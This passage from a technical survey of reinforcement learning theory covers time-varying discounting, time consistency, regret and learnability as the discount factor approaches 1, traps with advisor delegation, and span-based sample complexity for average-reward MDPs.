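The agent with γ = 0.98 ignores the unknown arm because it never looks further ahead than it did on its first day. Hutter proposed discounting that lets the horizon grow with age. Each step k of the calendar has a fixed weight wₖ, and the weights have a finite sum. Write Γₖ for the total weight from step k onward, wₖ + wₖ₊₁ + …. The value of a stream of rewards from step k is then

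(wₖrₖ + wₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …)/Γₖ.

With wₖ = γ^k, this is the usual scaled discounted sum. Other weights give a horizon that changes with age. The table uses Hutter's half-weight measure of the effective horizon.

| Discounting | Weight of step k | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 | At step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known lifetime of 20,000 steps | 1 up to the end, then 0 | half the remaining steps | about 9,950 | about 5,000 |
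| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99^k | constant | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | k | 100 | 10,000 |
| Power | 1/k^1.5 | about 3k | about 300 | about 30,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k(ln k)²) | about k² | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

Under the quadratic discount 1/(k(k+1)), the remaining weight Γₖ is exactly 1/k, because 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1). It therefore halves when the agent's age doubles. Hutter likes this kind of discounting because it needs no arbitrary time scale, and suggests that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes a discount based on the length of the shortest program that outputs k, which gives a horizon that grows faster than any computable function.

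Quadratic discounting solves the original bandit problem. The expected gain from trying the unknown arm at step k is proportional to 0.01 × Γₖ, because the arm may be better for the rest of time. The expected loss is proportional to 0.99 × wₖ, because the agent may lose one safe payment. As k grows, the loss falls faster than the gain, so trying the arm eventually becomes worthwhile, however small the chance that it is good. With a 1% chance, steps 196 and 197 tie as the best times to try it. With a 0.1% chance, the agent would wait about 2,000 steps. Hutter reports that quadratic discounting leads to agents whose value approaches the optimum in bandits and in MDPs where no mistake is permanent.

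### Average reward and future discounted value

An agent with weights like these evaluates its future rewards from the current time. Hutter asked how that value relates to the agent's average reward since the beginning. The Hardy–Littlewood theorem relates the two kinds of average when the starting point is fixed and γ goes to 1, whereas in Hutter's question the weights are fixed and the starting point goes to infinity.

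Hutter's main theorem covers any bounded stream of rewards and any weights that never increase. If the average over the first n steps has a limit, and the discounted value from step k onward has a limit as k grows, then the two limits are equal. Either limit can exist without the other, and the growth of the horizon determines when one implies the other:

- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, convergence of the average implies convergence of the future discounted value.
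- If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, convergence of the future discounted value implies convergence of the average.

For these results, Hutter measures the horizon by Γₖ/wₖ, which equals 1/(1−γ) for geometric discounting. Neither condition can be weakened, because for any non-increasing weights that violate one of them, the corresponding implication fails for some stream. Quadratic and power discounting satisfy both conditions, so for them each limit exists exactly when the other does.

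Three streams of ones and zeros show what can happen.

| Stream | Average so far | Future value, geometric | Future value, quadratic | Future value, near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | tends to 1/2 | alternates between 0.4975 and 0.5025 at γ = 0.99 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | tends to 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
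| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | tends to 1/2 |

With runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the current run becomes a negligible part of the agent's past, so the average settles. But the runs eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. At the start of a long run of ones, an agent with γ = 0.99 sees almost nothing but ones ahead. A horizon as long as the agent's age covers more and more runs, which balance out. With doubling runs, the current run is always a fixed share of the past, so the average never settles. Only a horizon that grows faster than the agent's age then covers enough runs to average 1/2.

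In the proof of the first implication, the future value from step k is a weighted combination of running averages at later steps, minus a correction for the reward the agent collected before step k. If all the running averages from step k − 1 on are within ε of the limit, the future value is within (1 + 2kwₖ/Γₖ)ε of it. For quadratic discounting, kwₖ/Γₖ is always below 1, so the error is at most 3ε. For geometric discounting, the ratio is (1−γ)k, which grows without limit, so the bound becomes useless.

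The theorem requires weights that never increase, because weights that are zero at every other step can leave out every 1 in the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Like the Hardy–Littlewood theorem, it applies to one given stream and doesn't imply that the policy with the best discounted value has the best average.

### Keeping to a plan

A simpler way to keep looking ahead is to plan a fixed number of steps into the future and move that window along. This can fail, as it does for Hutter's lazy immortal agent, which receives a single reward of (k−1)/k if it first acts at step k. With a window of two steps, acting now is worth (k−1)/k and acting at the next step is worth k/(k+1), which is more. So the agent plans to act at the next step, but when that step comes, the same comparison favors waiting again. It never acts and earns nothing. A window of 100 steps doesn't help, because the best plan is always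 to act on the last step of the window.

With an infinite horizon, this agent also never acts, but here the reason is that no best time to act exists. With a sliding window, the agent has an optimal plan at every step but abandons it at the next. Any of the discount sequences in the table avoids both problems, because some finite step is then best and the agent keeps to it. Under quadratic discounting, the best step is step 2, which gives a reward of 1/2.

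An agent is time-consistent if it never revises a plan merely because time has passed. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the agent use a different list of weights at every age. They show that it is time-consistent exactly when, for every k, the weights it uses at step k are proportional to those it used at step 1, for all steps from k on. Proportional weights are sufficient because they rank all plans the same way. They are also necessary, because the choice between a reward at step s and another at step t depends on the ratio of the two weights. If that ratio changes as the agent ages, we can pick two rewards whose own ratio lies between the old and new values, and the agent will switch from one to the other.

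Hutter's calendar weights pass this test because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, the agent gives the reward at step k the same weight regardless of the current step. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay, as they usually do in economics, only geometric discounting is consistent. The ratio of the weights at delays 0 and 1 must equal the ratio at delays 1 and 2, and so on, so each weight is the previous one times a constant.

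People often fail this test. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + delay in days), reproduces this reversal. The $110 is worth 3.44 and the $100 is worth 3.23 when both are a month away, but 30 days later they are worth 55 and 100.

The same test rules out raising γ as an agent gets older, which is an obvious way to make it more patient. Suppose the agent can take 1 unit of reward at step 11 or 1.5 units ten steps later. If it plans with γ = 0.9 at step 1, it values the larger reward about half as much as the smaller one. If its γ has risen to 0.99 by step 11, it values the larger reward about a third more than the smaller one, so it switches to waiting. An agent with quadratic discounting also becomes more patient, but it already accounts for this in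 its early plans.

Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the resulting loss by the total change in the weights from each step to the next, plus terms for the distant future, so rounding errors in a geometric discount can't cause anything like endless delay. An agent with a large inconsistency can limit the damage by predicting its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and prove that the game has an equilibrium in which no player gains by deviating at any point. For the lazy agent with a two-step window, one equilibrium is to act at even steps and wait at odd ones. At step 2 the agent knows it would not act at step 3, so it acts now and gets 1/2. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) builds on this approach.

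They also note that programs for games such as chess use a sliding window, since they search to a fixed depth. This seems to do little harm, as few games reward endless delay.

### Can the horizon outrun learning?

A horizon that grows with age leads the agent to try the unknown arm, but it also raises the standard for what the agent has to learn. Lattimore and Hutter prove that with quadratic discounting, no deterministic agent, computable or not, is even weakly asymptotically optimal for all deterministic computable environments.

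The proof again uses two actions, up and down. Up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, but in some environments a long enough run of downs unlocks a reward of 1. The horizon at step t is t steps, so a reward that takes t steps to unlock is still worth having. To find out whether it exists, the agent must play down from step t to step 2t, which takes as many steps as it has already taken. One such experiment lowers its average value over the first 2t steps by at least 1/64. If the agent runs infinitely many experiments, its average value never converges to the optimum in the environment where nothing unlocks. If it stops after finitely many, it misses the reward in an environment where the unlocking rule starts later, and stays at least 1/8 below the best value. With a fixed horizon, bursts of ln t steps were long enough to discover anything that mattered, and they barely lowered the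 average value.

Leike and colleagues report that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in random environments as long as the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. They show that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean however fast the horizon grows. Optimality in mean is compatible with long experiments because it only requires the probability of being in the middle of one to go to 0.

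Strong optimality remains an open question. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would lose it with an unbounded horizon, and "tenuously suspect" that no agent could have it for all computable environments. Inq's predictions eventually become accurate over any fixed number of future steps. But exchanging limits may fail here too. If the horizon at step t is the next t steps, it may grow faster than the range over which the predictions are accurate.

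Lattimore and Hutter's example doesn't prove the suspicion right, because a randomised agent can succeed in it. Suppose the agent starts a run of downs at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the run that starts at step 2^j, it gives up at each step with probability (ln j)/2^j, so the run lasts 2^j steps with probability about 1/j. These probabilities add up to infinity, so infinitely many runs reach their full length and the agent eventually unlocks any reward there is. But the agent expects each run to last at most 2^j/ln j steps, a vanishing share of its horizon, so its expected value approaches the best available even while it is exploring. Cohen and colleagues left open whether a single agent can do this in every computable environment.

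## Learning as the discount factor goes to one

Asymptotic optimality keeps the discounting fixed, takes time to infinity, and ignores any reward the agent lost along the way. We can instead choose a policy for the agent's whole life for each γ, score it from the first step, and let γ go to 1. The agent then has more and more time to learn, but all its mistakes still count against its score.

### Regret and learnable classes

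A policy's regret in an environment is the optimal scaled discounted value there minus the policy's own value, both measured from the first step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does regret. A policy that loses one unit of reward only at the first step has a regret of 1−γ, which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, while a policy that loses half a unit at every step has a regret of 1/2 for every γ.

A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one π_γ for each γ, such that for every environment μ in the class

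the regret of π_γ in μ goes to 0 as γ → 1.

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls this "non-anytime" learnability because the policy may depend on γ, so the agent has to know γ in advance.

The bandit with a safe arm and an unknown arm shows how this order of limits differs from the previous one. At γ = 0.98, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the unknown arm and has a regret of 0.5 if that arm is good. Above γ = 0.9899, it tries the arm at the first step, and its regret is 0 if the arm is good and 0.5(1−γ) if it is bad. The Bayes-optimal policies therefore learn both environments as γ goes to 1.

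If the payoffs are random, the agent needs many pulls to find the better arm. Suppose it pulls each of two arms m times and then sticks with the one that has the higher average payoff. Exploration adds at most m(1−γ) to the regret, and estimation error adds on the order of 1/√m. Setting m = (1−γ)^(−2/3) makes both terms equal to (1−γ)^(1/3). For an effective horizon of a million steps, that means 10,000 pulls of each arm and a regret of about 0.01 from each source. As γ approaches 1, the number of exploratory pulls grows without limit, but their share of the horizon goes to zero.

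*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a similar argument for all classes of bandits. Any class of environments with finitely many hidden states is also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

A countable class is learnable if each of its finite subsets is. To prove this, we list the environments as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and, for each n, take a family of policies that learns the first n. For discount factors above some γₙ, that family's regret is below 1/n in all n environments. We can choose these thresholds so that they increase towards 1, and use the n-th family between γₙ and γₙ₊₁. Each μₖ is among the first n environments once n ≥ k, so its regret goes to 0 as the discount factor goes to 1.

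### Bayes-optimal policies learn whatever is learnable

If a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it under any prior that gives every member positive weight. The proof uses the Bayesian regret, which is the average of a policy's regrets weighted by the prior:

B(π, γ) = the sum over μ of ζ(μ) × the regret of π in μ,

where ζ(μ) is the prior weight of μ. The best value in each environment does not depend on the agent's policy, so a policy that maximises expected value under the prior also minimises B.

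Suppose some family of policies learns the class, and let ε > 0. Some finite set of environments has all but at most ε/2 of the prior weight. The environments outside this set add at most ε/2 to the family's Bayesian regret B, because no regret exceeds 1. Inside the set, every regret is below ε/2 once γ is close enough to 1. The family's B is then below ε, and the Bayes-optimal policy's B is no larger, so it goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Since B includes the term ζ(μ) × regret in μ, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in any single environment μ is at most B/ζ(μ), which also goes to 0.

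The argument fails for an environment with zero weight, since the agent could do arbitrarily badly there without affecting B. An uncountable class always contains such environments, because no prior can give positive weight to uncountably many members.

The bound B/ζ(μ) also allows learning to be much slower in unlikely environments. Suppose that at each step the agent can either collect a reward of 0.5 or dig and receive 0. In environment k, the k-th dig opens a source that gives a reward of 1 per step from then on. One further environment has no source. The prior gives weight 1/2 to the environment with no source and 2^(−k−1) to environment k.

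After m unsuccessful digs, the next one succeeds with probability about 2^(−m−1). Digging again is worthwhile only while 2^(m+1) is below the effective horizon. With an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, the agent gives up after about 13 digs. It finds a source at depth 10 but misses one at depth 20, and in that case its regret is almost 0.5. Finding a source at depth 1,000 would take an effective horizon of about 2^1000 steps.

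A different prior can speed this up, but no family of policies makes the regret small in all these environments at once, so the convergence is not uniform even though the class is learnable. If the agent digs for a tenth of its effective horizon, its regret is nearly 0.05 when there is no source. If it digs for a share that shrinks to zero, it misses sources just below the depth where it stops.

Learning a class of environments also guarantees nothing about environments outside it. *Performance guarantees* describes a bandit agent that plays a bad action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1. This pattern soon breaks in a random bandit, so the agent can still learn the whole class. But in an environment outside the class where the observations always alternate, it plays the bad action forever.

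Bayes-optimal agents can fail in a similar way. In another example from the essay, observations spell out Morse code messages promising a long period of reward if the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its immediate reward. Each promise is false and is followed by another. Under some priors, the agent keeps complying for a fixed share of its effective horizon, so its regret does not vanish as γ approaches 1. Infra-Bayesianism, a later theory by Vanessa Kosoy and others, is meant to provide guarantees for environments outside the agent's class. The guarantees proved for it so far are "pretty weak", according to the essay.

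### Two environments that no agent can learn together

In the earlier example of two indistinguishable doors, one door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. A second environment swaps the rewards. If the agent picks the first door with probability p, its regret is 1−p in one environment and p in the other. These regrets add up to 1 for every γ, so at least one is 1/2 or more. So no family of policies learns both environments, although each is learnable on its own.

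Every agent is nevertheless asymptotically optimal in both, because all policies earn the same reward after the first step.

Whether regret vanishes here depends on how we divide the uncertainty into environments. If a fair coin toss within a single environment decides which door is good, even the best policy has an expected value of only 1/2. Every policy achieves that, so regret is 0. The agent's prospects are the same as with an even prior over the two environments, but regret is measured against a lower standard, because the best policy is now chosen without knowing how the coin landed.

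*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap in an MDP as an action that lowers the best achievable value in the limit as γ approaches 1. These are the actions that fail the gain equation. A mistake that loses a million units of reward but leaves the best long-run average unchanged is not a trap.

Proofs of low regret usually either assume that there are no traps or divide time into episodes. In some episodic models, the environment resets after each episode. In others, regret compares the agent only with the best policy from the state its earlier episodes left it in, so falling into a trap adds no regret in later episodes. Kosoy points out that neither approach suits an irreplaceable spacecraft, or surgery, if a simulation cannot capture all relevant details.

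### What to ask for when there are traps

If a class isn't learnable, Kosoy considers approximate Bayes-optimality the only obvious natural requirement. With a prior of 60% on one of the two environments above and 40% on the other, the Bayes-optimal agent picks the door that is good in the more likely environment. Its Bayesian regret is 0.4, the lowest possible.

Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a huge range of search problems for which none are known. Even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard.

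One response is to drop regret guarantees and aim only for high expected reward under the prior. Kosoy has resisted this for two reasons. Approximate Bayes-optimality seems tractable mainly in certain learnable classes, such as those without traps. Also, a guarantee for most individual environments would help explain why general intelligence succeeds in so many of them, while a guarantee about the average over a prior would not.

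Some classes with traps are learnable because the agent can identify the traps safely. Suppose that, before making an irreversible move, the agent can wait at a reward of 0 and receive one hint per step, and each hint is independently right with probability 0.6. After 500 hints, the probability that the majority is wrong is below 0.00005. At γ = 0.99999, waiting that long adds about 0.005 to the regret. If the number of hints goes to infinity as γ goes to 1, but more slowly than the effective horizon, both the probability of error and the regret from waiting go to zero.

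Kosoy has proposed a more general scheme in which each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions, including at least one Blackwell-optimal action in every state. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all remaining hypotheses. As it learns, it may rule out some hypotheses, which can make more actions available. There is an efficient way to check whether this process ends with enough safe actions for an optimal policy.

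An advisor can also supply the missing information. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can let the advisor choose an action and observe the choice. The advisor must never choose a trap, and in every state it must take a Blackwell-optimal action with some minimum probability. In the two-environment example, one delegation is enough because the advisor's choice reveals which door is safe.

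Kosoy's algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls too low, because otherwise a very unlikely hypothesis could force it to keep delegating.

For a finite set of hypotheses, regret is at most of order (1−γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). For an effective horizon of 100 million steps, these are 0.01 and 100, ignoring constant factors that grow with the number of hypotheses. Always delegating would not guarantee low regret. For example, in a bandit, where no arm is a trap, an advisor that picks arms at random satisfies both conditions but never improves.

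### How fast regret falls

How fast regret falls depends on whether the environment resets. Kosoy's essay *Entropic Regret I* shows that in a deterministic environment that resets every T steps, the regret of Thompson sampling is at most of order √(T(1−γ)). For fixed T, this bound is proportional to √(1−γ).

Without resets, the agent has to divide its life into intervals of T steps itself, and it may start each one in a bad state. If there are no traps, recovering loses at most a fixed amount of reward per interval, which adds regret of order 1/T. Longer intervals reduce this regret but add to the regret from learning, because the agent has fewer chances to change its policy. With T = (1−γ)^(−1/3), both kinds of regret are of order (1−γ)^(1/3).

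Kosoy later obtained a better rate for random transitions without resets, using a method by Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy. This result assumes that the best long-run average is the same from every state. The table leaves out constants.

| Setting | Order of the regret bound | Effective horizon of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, with resets | (1−γ)^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Deterministic, no resets, no traps | (1−γ)^(1/3) | 0.01 |
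| Random, no resets, equal long-run averages | √((1−γ) ln(1/(1−γ))) | 0.004 |
| Random, with traps and an advisor | (1−γ)^(1/4) | 0.03 |

Deterministic transitions are a special case of random ones, so the exponent 1/3 probably comes more from the method of proof than from the difficulty of learning without resets.

The constants can matter more than the exponents. In *Entropic Regret I*, the constants depend on the entropy of the prior and on the length of the longest sequence of observations in which no observation follows from the earlier ones. This length can be small even if the number of states is very large. For example, a row of 1,000 cells, each on or off, has 2^1000 states. If each cell's next state depends only on three neighbouring cells and on which of two actions the agent takes, and the reward is similarly local, the length is at most 24.

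No agent's regret can shrink faster than √(1−γ) uniformly over stochastic bandits as γ goes to one. If two arms differ by √(1−γ) in average payoff, it takes about 1/(1−γ) pulls to tell them apart, which is the whole effective horizon. For any fixed pair of arms, though, regret can fall almost in proportion to 1−γ.

### More data first, or γ first

So far, the agent has learned from data collected in its own lifetime, so the amount of data and the effective horizon grew together. We can also let them go to infinity separately. Suppose actions A and B lead to separate streams of noisy rewards with the same unknown average, and B also gives a single bonus of 1 at the start. The scaled discounted value of B is then exactly 1−γ higher than that of A.

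A learner knows about the bonus and estimates each stream's average from N samples. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two estimates has a typical error of √(2/N). The learner picks the action with the higher estimated discounted value. With normally distributed noise, the probability that it picks B depends only on (1−γ)√(N/2):

| Samples per action | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
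|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 76% | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 76% | 53% |
| 100,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 76% |

If N goes to infinity first, the learner finds the better action for every γ. If γ goes to 1 first, the bonus disappears from the learner's comparison and noise determines which action it picks, however large N is. If both change together, the learner succeeds reliably only if N grows faster than 1/(1−γ)².

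An agent that learns only from its own life gets about 1/(1−γ) samples within its effective horizon, which is far too few. Its regret still goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, because missing the bonus adds only 1−γ to it. The vanishing-regret criterion, like the average-reward criterion, therefore doesn't penalize finite losses.

To learn a policy that is also optimal at the higher rungs, the learner has to recognise ties in the average despite the noise. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm for communicating MDPs does this with its shrinking tolerance, t^(−1/4) after t steps. It takes random actions to estimate the model and has no discount factor. When actions tie at one rung, it uses the next rung to choose between them. The bonus example is a communicating MDP if the agent can switch from B's stream back to A's for a penalty of 2.

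This works because the tolerance shrinks more slowly than the noise. After 100 million steps, the tolerance is 0.01 and the typical error in comparing the two streams is about 0.0002, so the algorithm almost certainly treats them as tied and recommends B for its bonus. If two averages differ, the tolerance eventually falls below the difference. The probability of error therefore goes to zero at every rung, including Blackwell optimality.

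The disadvantage is that the algorithm takes much longer to detect small but real differences. If A's average were higher by 0.01, the typical error would fall below 0.01 after about 40,000 steps, but the tolerance would take about 100 million steps. In the meantime, the algorithm could keep recommending B because of a bonus that A's stream makes up for in 100 steps. It also never stops taking random actions, so its guarantee covers the policy it recommends, not the reward it collects while learning.

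The paper, which Boone and Tuynman presented at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, also explains why a learner can safely stop only if a single policy satisfies the nested equations for gain and bias. If several do, at least two of them could each become the only average-optimal policy after an arbitrarily small change to the rewards and transition probabilities, and finite data cannot rule out such a change.

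If only one policy satisfies the equations, it remains the only one after any small enough change to the model. Boone and Tuynman give a formula for how small the change must be, and their learner stops once its uncertainty about the model is below that level.

Bias matters even when a learner only has to achieve a nearly optimal average reward. Boone and Tuynman cite 2025 bounds on the number of samples this requires, and the bounds depend on the bias of the optimal policy. But a 2024 result shows that learners cannot reliably estimate that bias.

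### When exploration never ends

All these regret results assume bounded rewards. Under that assumption and with a fixed γ, once it is optimal for an agent to exploit what it knows, it can do so forever, as the bandit agent with γ = 0.98 does. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) shows that exploiting forever may not be optimal when rewards are unbounded and there are infinitely many actions.

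In one example, the agent guesses the opening entries of a hidden sequence of numbers. With one choice of parameters, a correct guess of k entries gives a reward of 2^k and a wrong one gives −2^(k−1). Suppose the longest opening the agent knows gives a reward of L. The agent can repeat that opening or add a guess at the next entry. The longer guess has probability 1/4 of being correct, for a reward of 2L, and otherwise gives −L. Its expected reward is −L/4, but a correct guess doubles the reward the agent can get from then on.

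Total discounted rewards can be infinite here, so Arumugam and colleagues use discounted overtaking, which compares discounted sums over n steps as n grows. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stops guessing now expects 10L in total. If it guesses once more and then stops, it expects

−L/4 + 0.9 × 1.25L × 10 = 11L.

One more guess is always worthwhile, so no policy that stops exploring is optimal. But an agent that always guesses has a negative expected reward at every step, and its expected discounted losses grow without limit. Hutter's lazy immortal agent has the same problem, because it always gains by delaying a little longer but does very badly if it delays forever.

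Arumugam and colleagues conclude that the agent should randomise between guessing and exploiting. They state that for every finite horizon, some policy that randomises at every step does at least as well as any other. This cannot be true if all policies are included, because a guess on a known last step has negative expected reward and no future benefit. The claim makes more sense if it is limited to agents that guess with the same probability q at every step.

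For these parameters, Arumugam and colleagues conjecture that the best q tends to 1/2 as the horizon grows. A direct calculation gives 4/5 instead. The expected reward at each step is (1 − 1.25q)L, and L grows on average by a factor of 1 + q/4. Of any two values of q below 4/5, the larger gives a higher expected total reward over a long enough horizon, because faster growth eventually outweighs a smaller share of L. At q = 4/5, the agent's expected reward is 0 at every step.

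## Choosing an objective for a long-horizon agent

The choice depends on whether the designer knows the agent's lifetime, cares about finite losses, expects the agent to recover from mistakes, and has an exact model or only an estimate. In a finite MDP it also depends on the span of the optimal bias h*, which is its largest value minus its smallest. If the best gain is the same from every state, the span is the most total reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one. When the lifetime is long compared with the span, most of the criteria lead to nearly the same average reward.

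### The span bound

Let g be the best gain, and suppose it is the same from every state, as in every weakly communicating MDP. The bias equation then implies, for every action a in every state s,

r(s,a) ≤ g + h*(s) − the expected h* of the next state,

with equality for actions that attain the maximum in the equation.

If we add this up over n steps, the h* terms cancel except at the two ends. No policy can have an expected total above ng + h*(first state) − the expected h* of its last state, and a policy that always takes maximising actions gets exactly this total. Only the last term can make such a policy worse than the best n-step plan, so its expected loss is at most the span of h*. If the span is 50, the policy loses at most 50 units in expectation, whether the agent runs for a thousand steps or a billion.

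For discounted rewards, we multiply the inequality at step t by γ^t before adding. The h* terms then combine into

h*(first state) − a weighted average of the expected h* at later steps,

with weights 1−γ, (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on, which add up to one. This difference lies between minus the span and plus the span. The best discounted sum is therefore within one span of g/(1−γ), and multiplying by 1−γ gives

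|discounted value − g| ≤ (1−γ) × span.

For a span of 50 and a tolerance of 0.01, γ = 0.9998 is enough, which is an effective horizon of 5,000 steps.

The same bound applies to the long-run average of a discount-optimal policy. Each reward counts towards the scaled value of the state where the agent receives it and of all earlier states, with weights that add up to one, so the average of these scaled values over a long run equals the policy's gain. Every scaled value is at least g − (1−γ) × span, so the gain is too. If the policy's discounted sum is up to δ below the best at any state, the lower bound on its gain falls by another (1−γ)δ. This argument reduces an average-reward problem to a discounted one.

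### Do finite losses matter?

If the designer only needs the average reward to be within a tolerance of the best, γ can be much further from 1 than Blackwell optimality requires, because the agent doesn't have to rank policies correctly when they differ by less than the tolerance. Consider again the agent that can stay for 0, or leave for a single reward of −1 followed by 0.0001 per step. The Blackwell threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of about 10,000 steps. The span is about 1, so γ = 0.99 gives an average within about 0.01 of the best. At that γ the agent stays, and loses 0.0001 per step compared with leaving. Shrinking the later reward to a billionth per step raises the threshold to an effective horizon of a billion steps but hardly changes the span.

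A tolerance of 0.01 per step still adds up to 10,000 units over a million steps. An advantage of a discount-optimal policy over one chosen only for its gain is that it would not waste a million steps, because that would lower its discounted sum.

If finite losses should matter when policies have the same average reward, bias optimality is the natural choice, or Blackwell optimality if earlier rewards should also break ties. Both criteria count finite losses only when the averages are exactly equal, so a designer who wants to weigh a large initial loss against a tiny permanent gain has to commit to a horizon or a discount factor.

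### Does the designer know the lifetime?

When an agent's lifetime is known to be n steps, the real objective is its total reward over those steps, but the best policy may need a different rule for each number of steps remaining. By the span bound, that policy earns at most one span more reward than a good average-reward policy, so it is worth the extra work mainly when the span is a large share of the total.

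If the agent has a constant chance of stopping at each step, the discounted sum is the real objective, with γ set by that chance. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this model can be inaccurate when the risk depends on the agent's state or actions. A robot that breaks down more often on stairs is better described by an MDP with a "broken" state that gives zero reward.

Average reward is a suitable objective when the lifetime is unknown but long compared with the span, but it fits poorly when the lifetime is short relative to the environment. *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Liu and Su, 2021) describes two regions joined by N states that each give a reward of −1. Suppose N is 1,000, and the agent earns 1 per step in its current region but could earn 3 per step in the other. Over 1,500 steps, staying earns 1,500 and crossing earns 500. Yet if the agent stays, its regret measured against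 the best gain grows by 2 per step, to a total of 3,000.

Liu and Su's alternative, γ-regret, compares the rewards the agent collects with what a discounting agent could expect from the same states:

the sum over T steps of (scaled discounted value of the current state − reward received).

In the example, crossing has a scaled value of 4γ^1000 − 1. At γ = 0.999 this is about 0.47, so staying is optimal and has no regret. At γ = 0.9999 it is about 2.62, and staying has a regret of 1.62 per step. The designer can therefore match γ to the time available. As γ goes to 1 with T fixed, γ-regret becomes ordinary average-reward regret.

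With S states and A actions, the lowest γ-regret that a learner can guarantee is of order √(SAT/(1−γ)), up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Su proved a weaker upper bound, which later work improved to this rate. Their bound doesn't require a weakly communicating MDP, unlike the average-reward bounds they review, because γ-regret compares the agent with an optimal policy starting from the agent's current state. An agent that falls into a trap therefore lowers its own benchmark and has little regret afterwards, which makes γ-regret a poor guide where mistakes are permanent.

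Other definitions of discounted regret are stricter. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) scores the learner at each step as if it would follow its current policy forever, so the learner gets no credit for later improvement.

### Is the model exact or estimated?

Linear programming can find even a Blackwell-optimal policy when the model is finite and known exactly. If the model is estimated, exact ties can prevent a learner from certifying an optimal policy, as Boone and Tuynman showed, but they don't prevent it from achieving a near-optimal average reward.

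Researchers usually measure how hard it is to learn a near-optimal policy by counting the samples needed from a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and action. The learner draws n samples for each state–action pair, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated MDP. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) proves that about H/ε² samples per pair are enough to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, where H is an upper bound on the span. This matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For H = 50 and ε = 0.01, it is 500,000 samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier analysis of the same reduction to a discounted problem needed H/ε³, or 50 million.

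The improvement comes from a tighter bound on the variance of the discounted sum. The standard bound is 1/(1−γ)², which is 25 million at γ = 0.9998. Zurek and Chen split time into blocks of H steps. The agent's expected future return varies by an amount of order H across the states where a block could end, so each block adds a variance of order H². An effective horizon contains about 1/((1−γ)H) blocks, so the total is of order H/(1−γ), or 250,000 when H = 50.

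In November 2026, Zurek and Chen removed the remaining logarithmic gap for learners that fix their sample sizes in advance. Their result sets the effective horizon to

1/(1−γ) = √(nH / ln(8SA/δ)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 1,000 state–action pairs, H = 50 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,000 steps for a million samples per pair and about 20,000 for 100 million. At this horizon, the span bound on the error from discounting is of the same order as the sampling error, so a longer horizon would bring little benefit. The discount factor and the amount of data approach their limits together, at a rate the theorem specifies.

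The result is less useful as a guide to actual sample sizes. Its error bound has a constant of 802, so guaranteeing an error of 0.01 in this example takes about four trillion samples per pair. Zurek and Chen didn't try to optimise the constant.

This choice of γ requires an upper bound on the span. Zurek and Chen cite newer methods that don't need one, some of which have drawbacks. They also analyse a method without γ, which computes a bias-optimal policy for the estimated MDP. In communicating MDPs, it needs about D/ε² samples per state-action pair, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here D is the diameter, which can be much larger than the span. The guarantee covers only the policy's average reward in the true MDP, so it doesn't conflict with Boone and Tuynman's result about exact optimality.

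Similar results now exist for more demanding objectives. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) adds constraints on a second stream of rewards. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets an adversary perturb the transitions and still estimates the worst-case gain with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The relevant span in this robust setting can be very different from the span of the unperturbed problem. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that neither determines the other, so a designer who knows the unperturbed span can't simply reuse it.

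### Can the agent recover from mistakes?

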